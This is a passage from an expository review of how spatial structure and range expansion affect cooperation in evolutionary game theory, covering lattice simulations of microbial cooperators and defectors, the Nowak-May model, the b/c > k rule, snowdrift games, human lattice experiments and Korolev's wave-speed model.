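Colonies like those of Van Dyken and colleagues could provide part of the answer. The equal-time argument uses only the expansion speeds of the two pure strains to predict how quickly a cooperator sector should widen if defectors take nothing from it at the boundary. Van Dyken and colleagues did not compare their colonies with this prediction. If cooperator sectors widened more slowly than predicted, the difference would measure how much ground they lose to exploitation at the boundary. Repeating the measurement at higher doses would show the dose at which the sectors stop widening.

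## Wang and Harrison's lattice simulation

The yeast experiment tested one organism at a few drug doses. Xiaoliang Wang and Andrew Harrison used a lattice model, published in 2022, to vary crowding, migration and the payoffs separately and find out how each affects cooperators. They also tested what happens when cells can steer towards or away from one another. The payoffs in the worked example (R = 0.3, S = 0, T = 0.5 and P = 0.1 per hour) come from their model.

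### The rules

The model divides space into a square grid of demes, each with room for N individuals. Its update rules come from *A Quantitative Test of Population Genetics Using Spatio-Genetic Patterns in Bacterial Colonies*, which applied them to equally fit bacteria. In every time step, each deme has one chance to grow and one chance to send out a migrant:

1. The share f of cooperators in the deme sets the growth rates, which are 0.3f for cooperators and 0.1 + 0.4f for defectors.
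2. The program picks one member of the deme at random. The probability that it reproduces is proportional to its growth rate, to the fraction of places in the deme that are occupied, and to the fraction that are free.
3. The program picks a member of the deme and a neighbouring deme at random. The probability that the individual moves there is proportional to the migration rate m, to the occupied fraction of its own deme, and to the free fraction of the other.

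The occupied fraction appears in the growth rule because only one individual per deme gets a chance to reproduce in each step, however many live there. Averaged over many steps, a type with growth rate W and n_i members in a deme of n individuals gains

W × n_i × (1 − n/N)

members per hour, which is logistic growth. The default settings are N = 20 and m = 0.1 per hour. Wang and Harrison ran the model with linear fronts, which advance in one direction, and with radial fronts, which spread outwards like a colony on a dish.

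In a half-full deme with five cooperators and five defectors, cooperators grow at 0.075 per hour and defectors at 0.15. Once a deme is full, no individual can reproduce in it or enter it, so its composition stops changing. In the simulation of Van Dyken and colleagues, by contrast, defectors keep gaining in full demes and can spread through settled territory behind the front. Cooperation persists more easily in Wang and Harrison's simulation because cooperators only have to survive at the edge.

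A cooperator's success depends mostly on who else settles its deme while the deme fills. If one cooperator and one defector settle an empty deme, the growth rates imply that it will fill with about three cooperators and 17 defectors, ignoring chance and later arrivals. If the cooperator arrives alone, its descendants can fill all 20 places.

A lone cooperator also grows at the full rate of 0.3 per hour, because the payoffs again depend on the share of cooperators in the deme, not their number. This rate is too high for microbes that grow poorly when sparse.

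### Decline, recovery and crowding

With the default settings, the cooperators' share of the population fell at first and then recovered after about 30 generations. The yeast colonies and the simulation of Van Dyken and colleagues showed a similar early dip. In a well-mixed population with these payoffs and unlimited room, cooperators would fall from 50% to 1% of the population within eight doublings. Cooperators still present after 30 generations therefore survived because of the spatial structure.

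Cooperators did better when demes held fewer individuals, when migration was slower and when they started at a higher share. A rough estimate shows why density and migration matter. A full deme of 20 individuals, each leaving at 0.1 per hour in one of four directions, sends a migrant into an empty neighbouring deme about every two hours. A lone cooperator takes 2.3 hours to double, so it has little time to grow alone before the next migrant arrives. At a migration rate of m = 0.5, a migrant arrives every 24 minutes and almost every new deme has many founders. With m = 0.1 and a deme size of N = 10, the interval is four hours.

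The ratio cmN²/8, which compares selection with demixing along a line of demes, supports the same conclusion. It increases by a factor of 2.8 when the number of individuals per deme rises from 15 to 25.

The 2022 paper explains the effects of density and migration in a sentence that seems to reverse what the simulations found, probably by mistake. In an earlier preprint, *Spatial alignment, group strategy and non-kin selection enable the evolution of cooperation*, Wang and Harrison (2021) state that low migration helps cooperators because they encounter defectors less often.

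Experiments on microbes support the effect of density, although they usually vary the number of founding cells rather than the capacity of each patch. *Experimental evolution in biofilm populations* describes a study of *Bacillus subtilis*, a bacterium whose cells share a costly secreted matrix. With fewer founders, cells divided more often before their clusters met, so the strains were more separated and non-producers exploited the matrix less. *Mechanisms driving spatial distribution of residents in colony biofilms* reports that lower founding density increases separation in various species.

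The values of N and m at which cooperators start to win probably don't apply to other populations. In this model, growth and movement slow as demes fill, and *Genetic drift in range expansions is very sensitive to density feedback* (2019) shows that such density dependence can control how strong drift is at the front. The values might be quite different if cells could push into crowded demes.

### Whether growth or chance starts the separation

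Wang and Harrison attribute the recovery to a feedback loop. Pure cooperators outgrow pure defectors, so they settle empty ground quickly. In their view, this separates them from defectors, which protects them from exploitation and helps them spread further.

The problem with this explanation is that it requires cooperators and defectors to be separated already, because cooperators outgrow defectors only when the two live apart.

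Wang and Harrison's own neutral run suggests that chance starts the separation into sectors. When they gave both types the same growth rate, the front still separated, much as colonies of equally fit bacteria do, so differences in growth are not needed to start the process. The early dip in cooperators also fits this explanation. If their faster growth had created the sectors, we would not expect them to lose ground while the sectors were forming.

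Van Dyken and colleagues also put chance first, with competition between neighbouring demes coming afterwards.

Weinstein, Lavrentovich and colleagues (2017), in *Genetic drift and selection in many-allele range expansions*, observed this order in non-cooperating strains of *E. coli* that expanded at different speeds. The fastest strains advanced at about 1.18 mm per day and the slowest at 1.07. Distinct sectors had formed by the time the colonies reached a radius of 3.5 mm. At that point, each strain's share varied widely between colonies around its starting value, as expected from chance. As the colonies grew to 10 mm, the slowest strain lost ground on average.

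Weinstein and colleagues also estimated how far a front must advance before selection matters more than the random wandering of sector boundaries. On a straight front, this distance is

L_s = D_w/v_w²,

where D_w measures how much a boundary wanders and v_w is how far it moves sideways, on average, for each unit of advance. With their values of 0.1 mm for D_w and 0.06 for v_w, the distance is about 28 mm, far more than the 6.5 mm that the colonies grew after sectors formed. Chance therefore remained important long after the strains had separated.

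A larger lead in speed should shorten this distance. Pure cooperators in Wang and Harrison's model advance about 73% faster than pure defectors, whereas the fastest *E. coli* strains had a lead of about 9%. But for a 9% lead on a smooth front, the equal-time argument would give a v_w of 0.43, about seven times what Weinstein and colleagues measured. Their colonies had rough edges, where random bulges largely masked those caused by faster growth. Applying the smooth-front formula to cooperators could therefore underestimate how long it takes for their speed to dominate.

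Faster growth may still help cooperators well before sectors become visible. If a single cell landed in an empty deme with 20 places and no cells arrived or left for the next ten hours, a cooperator would grow to about ten cells and a defector to two or three. The cooperators would leave less room for later arrivals and send out more migrants. Growth rate therefore affects whether a lone cell's descendants persist, even though chance determines which cell lands alone.

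Hallatschek and Nelson reach a similar conclusion for mutations with a fixed advantage. Selection biases how boundaries wander, which makes a beneficial mutation more likely to escape drift and establish a sector. According to *Radial Domany-Kinzel Models with Mutation and Selection* (2012), a small sector that survives drift can take over the whole population almost predictably. Wang and Harrison's feedback is plausible for cooperators once a few demes hold no defectors, but it does not explain how the first such demes arise.

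Growth could create separation directly in one way, by thinning the growing layer and so strengthening drift, as faster growth did in the simulations of Nadell and colleagues. This would separate two equally fast types just as well, so it does not depend on an advantage for cooperators. It also cannot explain Wang and Harrison's results, because cells in their model compete only for places, not for nutrients.

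Comparing the game with the neutral run could measure how much cooperators' growth contributes to the separation. If growth helps create the separation, single-type demes should appear sooner in the game than in the neutral run. If growth only acts afterwards, the two runs should look alike until cooperator sectors begin to widen.

### Lowering P while raising T

Wang and Harrison's main evidence that growth matters is a test in which they varied T and P but kept their sum constant. Cooperators won more often as P fell, even though T rose by the same amount. Wang and Harrison conclude that cooperators benefit more from a larger growth advantage over defectors than from a smaller temptation to defect.

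Keeping T + P constant has a useful side effect. In an even mixture, defectors outgrow cooperators by (T + P − R − S)/2, and the mean growth rate is (R + S + T + P)/4. Neither changes in the test, so populations that start half and half face the same initial selection whatever the value of P. They differ only once the mixture becomes uneven, as these values for T + P = 0.6, the sum of the default payoffs, show:

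| P | T | Cooperators' speed relative to defectors' | Defectors' lead at f = 0.1 | Defectors' lead at f = 0.5 | Defectors' lead at f = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.55 | 2.45 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.73 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.22 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.11 |

(The speeds are for pure populations, and the leads are differences in growth rate per hour within a deme.)

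The simplest explanation for the result is that P sets the speed of defector sectors. Pure defectors advance at 2√(DP), so halving P from 0.1 to 0.05 slows their sectors by 29% and leaves the speed of cooperator sectors unchanged. If so, the test confirms that the faster sector tends to win, which the theory of sector competition already predicts, but provides little evidence about what creates the sectors.

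The speed of defector sectors may be only part of the explanation, because a low P also weakens selection against cooperators where they are rare. When cooperators make up a tenth of a deme, defectors outgrow them by 0.07 per hour if P is 0.05 and by 0.19 per hour if P is 0.2. Cooperators may therefore survive the early decline in more places, which would raise their chance of winning even if sectors of both types advanced at the same speed.

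Raising T hurts cooperators because it helps defectors invade their sectors. When T + P = 2R, as with the default payoffs, T − R equals R − P. Comparing the speed of this invasion with the speed at which a cooperator sector spreads sideways would then predict a tie at every value of P, and so could not explain a higher chance of winning at low P. The difference may come from the early stage, or defectors may invade more slowly than the comparison assumes because they can enter only demes with free places.

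The claim that P matters more than T also depends on whether changes are measured in absolute or relative terms. The test changes both payoffs by the same amount per hour, but lowering P from 0.1 to 0.05 halves it, while raising T from 0.5 to 0.55 increases it by only a tenth. If Wang and Harrison had changed both by the same percentage, T might have looked more important.

Each point in the test comes from only ten runs. If cooperators win five of ten, the 95% confidence interval for their true chance of winning runs from about 19% to 81%. Three wins at one value of P and seven at another could easily differ by chance. A steady trend over many values is more convincing than any single point, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size or the value of P at which cooperators start to win most runs.

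### Cells that chase or flee

Many microbes can move towards or away from chemicals, an ability called *chemotaxis*. Wang and Harrison let cooperators use it to avoid defectors, or defectors use it to seek out cooperators. In a population expanding over empty ground, each ability hurt the type that had it, contrary to what one might expect.

Wang and Harrison first added chemotaxis to cooperators in radial expansions with N = 20 and m = 0.1 per hour, conditions in which cooperators win if everyone moves at random. When cooperators fled defectors strongly enough, defectors won instead. In the 2022 simulations, this happened when k_A, the strength of the cooperators' chemotaxis, exceeded 2 with 15 individuals per deme, or 0.3 with 25 per deme.

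They suggest that fleeing draws cooperators away from the empty ground ahead. A deme without defectors may already contain several cooperators. A cell that moves there is safe from exploitation, but it takes up a place among other cooperators and loses the chance to settle new territory first. Cooperators win an expansion by settling empty ground before defectors do, so fleeing can hurt cooperators as a whole even when it is safer for the individual.

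The threshold is probably lower in denser demes because cooperators there were already close to losing. Higher density helps defectors even without chemotaxis, so a smaller loss of ground is enough to change the outcome.

To test the effect of chasing, Wang and Harrison raised the migration rate m to 0.5 per hour, a rate at which defectors win when everyone moves randomly. Cooperation became more likely as defectors chased cooperators more strongly. Chasing draws defectors into the demes with the most cooperators, so small groups of cooperators elsewhere can reproduce undisturbed. It also makes defectors follow cooperators into new territory instead of getting there first. Extra movement cannot explain the result, because faster random migration harms cooperators.

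Funk and Hauert's (2019) model in *Directed migration shapes cooperation in spatial ecological public goods games* gives partly similar results for a different reason. Their populations need a public good to survive, so defectors cannot survive without cooperators. Cooperators that flee defectors move readily into empty space, but defectors follow them, and the cooperators may spread too thinly to keep the population alive. In Wang and Harrison's model, fleeing harms cooperators by keeping them out of empty space.

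In Funk and Hauert's model, the closest parallel to Wang and Harrison's fleeing cooperators is a population whose cooperators move towards one another. This slows the population's expansion and can stop it. But the resulting clusters help cooperators, because a dense group produces more of the public good. In Wang and Harrison's model, cooperators gain nothing from being more numerous once a deme is free of defectors, so clustering mainly loses them territory.

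Funk and Hauert's results for chasing are closer to Wang and Harrison's. Defectors that chase cooperators crowd into places where cooperators are common, which lets other cooperators escape into unoccupied territory. Chasing also makes the whole population more likely to die out, a risk that does not arise in Wang and Harrison's model because defectors there can live without cooperators.

Moving away from defectors can help cooperators when the population is not expanding into new territory. In *Moving Away from Nasty Encounters Enhances Cooperation in Ecological Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Wu, Fu and Wang (2011) simulated a fixed number of individuals occupying half the sites on a lattice. A cooperator that met a defector moved to a nearby empty site if it could. Cooperators formed clusters and often took over, especially when individuals had many encounters between rounds of selection. The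 empty sites were scattered among the occupied ones, so cooperators that fled did not fall behind in a race for new territory.

Chasing is not always self-defeating either. In Ichinose, Saito and Suzuki (2013), *Collective Chasing Behavior between Cooperators and Defectors in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma*, individuals cannot sense one another, but they inherit a preferred direction of movement. Groups of cooperators moved across the lattice until mutation produced defectors among them. These defectors kept moving in the same direction and nearly wiped the groups out. The defectors started inside the groups they exploited, whereas the chasing defectors in Wang and Harrison's model had to compete with cooperators for empty ground from the start.

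## Spatial reciprocity compared with expansion into empty space

Most research on the spatial Prisoner's Dilemma deals with populations that have nowhere to expand. Every lattice site is occupied, so a type can spread only by replacing its neighbours. Cooperators can still survive, because those in clusters mostly meet one another. This effect, known as *spatial reciprocity*, is easy to confuse with the effect of range expansion because both depend on clusters. But a cluster on a full lattice can grow only by taking sites from defectors, which usually requires a much larger benefit of cooperation than expanding into empty space does.

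### Copying the most successful neighbour

Martin Nowak and Robert May introduced the best-known model in 1992. In *Spatial Games*, Nowak (2006) describes a version with 100 × 100 sites, each holding one cooperator or defector. In every round, each player plays the game with its eight nearest neighbours and adds up the payoffs. All players then simultaneously adopt the strategy of their highest-scoring neighbour, or keep their own if no neighbour did better. The starting arrangement is random, but the rest of the process is deterministic.

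The payoffs are R = 1, S = 0 and a P so small that it hardly matters, which leaves the temptation T as the only parameter. Its effect depends on the shape of the boundary between the two types:

- Along a straight boundary, a defector touches three cooperators and scores 3T, while the cooperator opposite touches five and scores 5. Cooperators advance if T is below 5/3.
- At the corner of a square block of defectors, a defector touches five cooperators and scores 5T. The best score a cooperator can have is 8, so defectors advance if T is above 8/5.

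When T is between 8/5 and 5/3, both cooperators and defectors can spread. Clusters of cooperators keep growing, colliding and breaking up, but the cooperators' share stays near 30% for most starting arrangements. Cooperators dominate when T is below 8/5, and defectors take over when it is above 5/3, except for a few static clusters of cooperators.

In the original 1992 version, players also played against themselves. This adds 1 to every cooperator's score and almost nothing to a defector's, which moves the range of T where both types can advance to between 9/5 and 2. The textbook chapter *Spatial interactions on a grid* reproduces this version with T = 1.85 and gives a long-run cooperator share of about 0.318.

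A lone cooperator always disappears after one round, because it scores nothing. In the version without self-play, a 2 × 2 block grows if T is below 3/2. A 3 × 3 block grows if T is below 5/3 and survives without growing if T is between 5/3 and 8/3.

Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological traps in evolutionary games*, ran this version 1,000 times at each of many values of T, starting with equal numbers of each type. After 100 rounds, cooperators made up 43% of the population at T = 1.60, 21% at 1.65 and 0.02% at 1.67. Above T = 5/3, every stable cluster was a solid rectangle of at least 3 × 3 cooperators. A share of 0.02% is an average of two cooperators per lattice, and the smallest such block contains nine, so most runs must have ended with no cooperators. Defectors cannot break up such a block, but one rarely forms from a random mixture.

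Cooperation depends on the shape of the neighbourhood as well as its size. When Segovia-Martin replaced the lattice with a random network in which everyone still had eight neighbours, cooperation began to decline at a T of about 1.1 and fell to 19% by 1.45. In a random network, a player's neighbours are rarely each other's neighbours, so compact blocks cannot form.

These results come from a mild version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A player facing a defector gets almost the same payoff from cooperating (S) as from defecting (P). This puts the game on the border with the snowdrift game, where S exceeds P.

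Hauert (2002), in *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games*, varied both S and T and found that space helped cooperators in only a small part of the full Prisoner's Dilemma range. On a lattice with four neighbours per site, this part roughly matched the conditions under which the corner of a block of cooperators can grow. In the donation form of the game, a cooperator at the corner has two cooperating neighbours and scores 2b − 4c, while a defector next to it touches one cooperator and scores b, so the corner grows if b exceeds 4c. Randomness in whom players copied reduced the range further. Cooperators could hardly persist when players copied neighbours with probabilities proportional to the neighbours' scores.

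### The rule b/c > k

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, derived a general condition for cooperation in fixed populations. Individuals occupy the sites of a network, and each has k neighbours. A cooperator pays c for every neighbour and gives each of them b. Natural selection favours cooperation if

b/c > k.

"Favours" here means relative to a population without selection, in which the descendants of any one of N individuals eventually take over with probability 1/N. If the rule holds, a single cooperator among defectors has a higher chance than this of taking over, and a single defector among cooperators has a lower one. In a population of 100, a cooperator whose chance is just above 1/N would still fail about 99% of the time.

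The derivation assumes that the population is much larger than k and that selection is weak, meaning that payoffs have only a small effect on fitness. Ohtsuki and colleagues also keep the population size fixed and every site occupied. Their main model uses *death–birth updating*, in which a random individual dies and its neighbours compete for the vacant site with chances proportional to their fitness.

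To see where k comes from, suppose that a cooperator and a defector compete for a vacant site. Each has k − 1 other neighbours. Because offspring settle next to their parents, the cooperator has, on average, one more cooperator among these neighbours than the defector does. The extra cooperator is worth b, but the cooperator pays c for each of its k neighbours. Its lead is therefore

b − kc,

which is positive when b/c exceeds k. The average of one extra cooperator comes from an approximation that tracks pairs of neighbours but not larger patterns. Simulations of up to 500 individuals agreed well with the rule, although cooperators often needed a slightly higher ratio, especially in the smaller populations.

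Reversing the order of death and birth removes the cooperators' advantage. In *birth–death updating*, an individual reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. A competing cooperator and defector are therefore neighbours. The cooperator's other neighbours still include one more cooperator than the defector's, but the defector also has the competing cooperator as a neighbour. Both receive the same amount of help, and only the cooperator loses c by giving it, so cooperators have no advantage at any ratio of b to c. Taylor similarly found that local competition can cancel the benefit of helping neighbours. Under death–birth updating, the competitors are usually two steps apart, so a cooperator's help goes less directly to its rivals.

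*Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026) still gives this sensitivity to the order of events as an example of how a model's details decide whether cooperation evolves when payoffs affect birth rates. Ohtsuki and colleagues also considered imitation, in which a random individual keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour's, with probabilities proportional to fitness. The condition then becomes b/c > k + 2.

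The threshold is less sensitive to uneven surroundings. Kargaran, Kaveh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Predicting success of cooperators across arbitrary heterogeneous environmental landscapes*, simulated square lattices on which cooperators at "rich" sites gave larger benefits than those at "poor" sites. With death–birth updating and four neighbours, the threshold stayed at 4. (For a ring of sites they report a threshold of 1, which conflicts with the value of 2 that Ohtsuki and colleagues calculated.)

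A cooperator's chance of taking over was about 4% higher than on a uniform lattice when rich and poor sites formed separate regions, and about 5% lower when they alternated in a checkerboard pattern. These are relative changes in a small probability. The arrangement had a larger effect on timing, since separate regions allowed cooperators and defectors to coexist for extremely long periods.

### Why space can harm cooperation in the snowdrift game

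A fixed lattice can also reduce cooperation. Christoph Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported in 2004 that this often happens in the snowdrift game, in which cooperators survive without spatial structure. Hauert's *Cooperation in structured populations* (2004) explains that compact clusters protect cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but the snowdrift game hinders them.

In the snowdrift game, a player does best by doing the opposite of its partner. On a lattice, this breaks up blocks of cooperators and creates more contact between cooperators and defectors.

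Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010), in *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*, scale the payoffs so that R = 1, P = 0, T = 1 + v and S = 1 − v, where v = c/(2b − c). In a well-mixed population, the cooperators' share settles at 1 − v, so some cooperators persist whenever v is below 1. On a lattice with eight neighbours per site, a lone cooperator among defectors scores 8(1 − v), and each of its neighbours scores 1 + v. The cooperator survives only if its score is at least as high as theirs, which requires v to be no more than 7/9, or about 0.78.

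At v = 0.8, a well-mixed population would keep 20% cooperators. On the lattice, the lone cooperator scores 1.6 and each neighbouring defector scores 1.8, so cooperation dies out. The cooperator competes with the same defectors that it helps, whereas in a well-mixed population most defectors rarely meet a cooperator and score close to zero.

The simulations of Fu and colleagues also showed that when cooperation was costly in the snowdrift game, cooperators formed small, branching clusters and had more defectors than cooperators as neighbours. Assortment helps cooperators in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but here it put them at a disadvantage. Hauert's earlier survey likewise found that spatial structure generally reduced cooperation in the snowdrift game, although it increased cooperation for some payoffs and copying rules.

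At an expanding frontier, the shape of the clusters depends less on the payoffs, because strong drift can produce single-type sectors even when selection favours a mixture.

### Invading a lattice full of defectors

Fu and colleagues also studied how a few cooperators spread in the Prisoner's Dilemma. They placed a small square of cooperators, typically 5 × 5, in the middle of a lattice of defectors. At each step, a random player compared its score with a random neighbour's. If the neighbour had scored higher, the player copied its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference.

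The outcome depended on the ratio of cost to benefit, c/b:

| c/b | What happened to the cooperators |
|---|---|
| Below 0.06 | They spread as one connected cluster with strips of defectors inside |
| 0.06 to about 0.15 | They spread as many separate, compact clusters |
| 0.14 | A cluster needed about 60 members to survive |
| Above about 0.15 | Every invasion failed |

A successful invasion began slowly while the original square rearranged itself. The number of cooperators then grew with the square of time, like the area of a disc whose radius increases steadily, until they reached the edge of the lattice. Fu and colleagues left no empty sites, so cooperators could gain a site only when a defector there changed strategy. The population therefore stayed the same size, although on a map the spread of cooperators looks much like a growing colony.

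The threshold of 0.15 means that b must be about 6.7 times c. Along a perfectly straight boundary, b would only have to exceed 4c, because a cooperator there has five cooperating neighbours and scores 5b − 8c, while the defector opposite scores 3b. With b = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the cooperator scores 1.7 and the defector 1.5.

An invasion with these values would still fail, because c/b is 0.2. Cooperators probably lose at this ratio because a real cluster has corners, and random copying keeps making its edge more ragged. A cooperator at the corner of a square has only three cooperating neighbours and scores 0.7, while some of the defectors touching it score 1.5. In Nowak's deterministic model, cooperators similarly win along straight boundaries but lose along irregular ones when T is between 8/5 and 5/3.

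### How the two mechanisms differ

| | Spatial reciprocity on a full lattice | Expansion into empty space |
|---|---|---|
| What forms clusters | Payoffs if players copy the best scorer; mainly local reproduction if selection is weak | Chance, through drift among the few founders at the frontier |
| Population size | Fixed | Grows |
| How a type spreads | Neighbours copy it, or its offspring replace others | Its offspring settle on empty ground |
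| What a cluster of cooperators gains | Higher scores, and sites that defectors held | A faster advance and more new territory |
| Condition on b and c | b/c > 4 with four neighbours, death–birth updating and weak selection | b > c for faster sectors, which is necessary but not sufficient |
| How long the effect lasts | As long as the structure, payoffs and updating rule stay the same | As long as the population has new ground to settle |

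The contrast between payoffs and chance in the first row is clearest for Nowak and May's model, but even there the first blocks of cooperators have to come from a random starting arrangement. Under weak selection, most clustering occurs because offspring settle beside their parents, which would happen even if the types were equally fit. The two mechanisms differ more reliably in where an extra offspring can settle, since on a full lattice it must replace another individual, while at a frontier it can move into empty space.

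Empty space can allow cooperators to win under an order of events that prevents them from winning on a full lattice. In Wang and Harrison's simulation, as in birth–death updating, individuals reproduce according to their growth rates without waiting for a neighbour to die, but their offspring fill empty sites instead of replacing neighbours.

The conditions on b and c also describe different outcomes. The condition b > c only means that cooperator sectors advance faster, whereas b/c > k takes into account competition between the two types, but only gives cooperators a better-than-neutral chance of taking over.

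The values in the simulations of Van Dyken and colleagues, b = 0.5 and c = 0.1, satisfy both b > c and b/c > 4. One might therefore suspect that their cooperators owed their success to ordinary spatial reciprocity. But a ratio of 5 falls short in most of the other models of occupied lattices:

| Model | Required b/c | Is 5 enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Four neighbours, death–birth updating | 4 | Yes |
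| Four neighbours, some sites empty, no migration | About 5.3 | No |
| Four neighbours, imitation | 6 | No |
| Eight neighbours, Fu and colleagues' copying rule | About 6.7 | No |
| Eight neighbours, death–birth updating | 8 | No |
| Birth–death updating | No ratio is enough | No |

(The figure for a lattice with some empty sites comes from a condition that Ohtsuki and colleagues attribute to Minus van Baalen and David Rand, k²/(k − 1). It concerns whether rare cooperators begin to increase, not whether they eventually take over.)

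These thresholds are not fully comparable, because the models differ in how strong selection is and in what counts as success. In Fu and colleagues' model, for instance, the cooperators started as a cluster and only had to reach the edge of the lattice. This may be why they needed a lower ratio than a lone cooperator does under the rule for eight neighbours.

A more direct reason to reject the suspicion is that, with the same b and c, the cooperators' share fell and never recovered in the simulated populations that could not expand. The recovery in the expanding populations must therefore have come from the expansion. A b/c ratio above 4 was not enough to stop the decline because the rule for four neighbours assumes one individual per site, so that a cooperator and its rival have different neighbours, whereas everyone in a deme shares the same benefit. For full demes of 50, Taylor's calculation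 would require b to be more than 50 times c.

Values that satisfy only one of the two conditions would provide a better test of the difference. With b = 0.5 and c = 0.2, b/c is 2.5, too low to satisfy the rule on a square lattice, but pure cooperators would still advance 14% faster than pure defectors. They might still fail, because the higher cost would also make it harder for them to form sectors.

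Spatial reciprocity could maintain cooperation after an expansion ends. The front leaves behind large clusters of cooperators in a full habitat. In the simulations of Fu and colleagues, larger clusters were more likely to survive when c/b was just below the threshold, but size made no difference above it. An expansion might therefore help cooperators that could persist in a full lattice but are too rare to invade it. Cooperators whose benefit is too small for spatial reciprocity to maintain them would start to decline again, as long as individuals in the full habitat kept reproducing and replacing one another.

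### Experiments with people

Researchers have tested spatial reciprocity by asking people to play the Prisoner's Dilemma on virtual lattices. In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) placed 169 volunteers on a 13 × 13 lattice. Each played anonymously with eight neighbours and chose the same action against all of them. Two cooperators earned 7 cents each, a defector earned 10 cents from a cooperator, and anyone facing a defector earned nothing.

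The volunteers first played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours. Cooperation began above 50% and levelled off after about 25 rounds. In the next 60 rounds, the researchers shuffled everyone's position each time, which removed the lattice structure, and cooperation stayed at around 20%. When the volunteers returned to fixed positions for another 58 rounds, cooperation started at 32% and again fell to about the same level as with shuffled neighbours.

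The payoffs should have suited Nowak and May's mechanism. The temptation was about 1.43 times the reward, well below the ratio of 8/5 at which defectors start to expand in the version without self-play. When Grujić and colleagues simulated players who copied their best neighbour on the same small lattice, cooperation either vanished or rose close to 100%, depending on the starting arrangement, and never settled at the level they saw in people.

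The volunteers did not seem to follow the copying rule. They matched their most successful neighbour's action in more than 70% of decisions, but with only two actions available, chance alone could explain this. Many were instead more likely to cooperate when many of their neighbours had done so, but only if they had also cooperated on their own last move.

*Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments* (Grujić, Röhl and colleagues, 2012) reports a similar result from a larger sample of 400 people. They played in groups of 16, each on a 4 × 4 lattice with four neighbours per player. Players in fifteen groups kept the same neighbours for 25 rounds, while those in the other ten had new neighbours every round. Neither the level of cooperation nor the way people changed strategy differed significantly between the two conditions.

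This time people copied successful neighbours slightly more often than expected by chance. But they also tried actions that nobody around them had just used, which prevents stable clusters from forming. When the team simulated the decision rules fitted to the data, a lattice gave cooperators no advantage, even in much larger populations.

In *Short-Range Mobility and the Evolution of Cooperation*, Antonioni, Tomassini and Sánchez (2015) placed 20 people on an 8 × 8 grid. After choosing an action, each player could move to a neighbouring empty cell. Cooperation fell from about 40% and stabilised near 20%. Small clusters of cooperators formed but dissolved within a few rounds, as cooperators at the edge moved away from defectors or began to defect.

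That experiment had no comparison group with shuffled neighbours, so Antonioni and colleagues compared its result with earlier studies on fixed grids. Its payoffs correspond to a benefit of 6 and a cost of 2, a ratio of 3, while players came to have about four neighbours on average. The rule b/c > k would therefore not have predicted a rise in cooperation, even if people had followed death–birth updating.

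Together, the experiments are good evidence that a fixed lattice does little to promote cooperation among people who choose their actions freely. They are weaker evidence about microbes, which inherit their type and cannot switch to defection when a neighbour exploits them. They also do not test range expansion. Antonioni and colleagues left more than two thirds of their grid empty, but successful players earned money instead of producing offspring to fill it.

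## Cooperators who outrun defectors

Cooperators can also separate from defectors along the direction of expansion. In a narrow habitat, such as a row of wells, there is no neighbouring sector to overtake, but cooperators may still pull ahead and settle all the new ground, leaving defectors to follow through territory that cooperators already occupy. Korolev worked out when this happens, using a model in which cooperation helps the whole population grow and low density favours cooperators.

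### Linking growth to selection

The model describes a population of density n along a line, and p is the share of defectors at each point. Density grows locally at the rate

g·n(K − n)(n − n*),

where K is the carrying capacity and g sets the overall pace. The quantity n* is the Allee threshold. If it is positive, a population sparser than n* shrinks, because its members are too few to sustain one another.

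Defectors raise this threshold. In the numerical examples, Korolev sets n* = n₀/(1 − p), so the population needs a cooperator density of at least n₀ to grow. If n₀ is a tenth of the carrying capacity, an even mixture needs a total density of a fifth of the carrying capacity, and a population with more than 90% defectors cannot sustain itself.

Selection changes the share of defectors at the rate

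s·p(1 − p)(p* − p),

where s is the strength of selection and p* is the share of defectors at which selection is balanced. This is the number that separates the snowdrift game (p* between 0 and 1) from the Prisoner's Dilemma (p* above 1). In Korolev's model, it has one value above a critical density n̄ and a lower value below it. (Korolev writes n̄ as c̄, but c already stands for the cost of cooperating here.) In two of the examples, p* is 0.5 in crowded places and −4.5 in sparse ones. No population can contain a negative share of defectors, so in sparse places cooperators gain until no defectors remain.

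Yeast that feeds on sucrose gives a reason to expect this pattern, because the little sugar a cooperator keeps matters more where cells are sparse. Korolev cites experiments with budding yeast in which the equilibrium share of defectors rose with density. Since density falls to zero at the tip of any front, cooperators would have their advantage where the population settles new ground.

### Three speeds

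The outcome depends on how fast three different waves travel.

**Cooperators alone** advance into empty space at

v_c = √(Dg/2) × (K − 2n₀),

provided that n₀ is at least −K/2. Below that, the formula 2√(DW) applies again, with W equal to the growth rate at low density. A higher Allee threshold slows the cooperators, and at half the carrying capacity it stops them altogether.

**Defectors invading settled cooperators** advance at

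v_i = 2√(Ds·p*),

with p* at its value for crowded conditions. This is the Fisher wave again, except that a rare defector's advantage over cooperators, s·p*, replaces the growth rate W.

**A mixed wave**, in which both types spread into empty space together, moves at a speed v_m that can generally be found only by solving the full equations numerically.

If v_i exceeds v_c, defectors always catch up and the wave stays mixed. If v_c exceeds v_i, the wave may stay mixed or it may split in two, with cooperators settling the empty ground at speed v_c and defectors invading them from behind at speed v_i. Korolev illustrates both outcomes with two runs that differ only in the critical density:

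| Critical density, n̄ | Outcome | Speed of cooperators | Speed of defectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of K | Mixed wave | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 90% of K | Split wave | 0.69 | 0.44 |

After the split, the stretch of pure cooperators lengthens by 0.25 units of distance per unit of time. Defectors also keep spreading, but their share of the whole population falls as long as there is empty ground ahead.

The mixed wave is only slightly slower than a wave of cooperators alone, although defectors make up half of the population behind its front. If the front were also half defectors, the speed formula would give 0.52 instead of 0.66. The front moves faster because low density has increased its share of cooperators.

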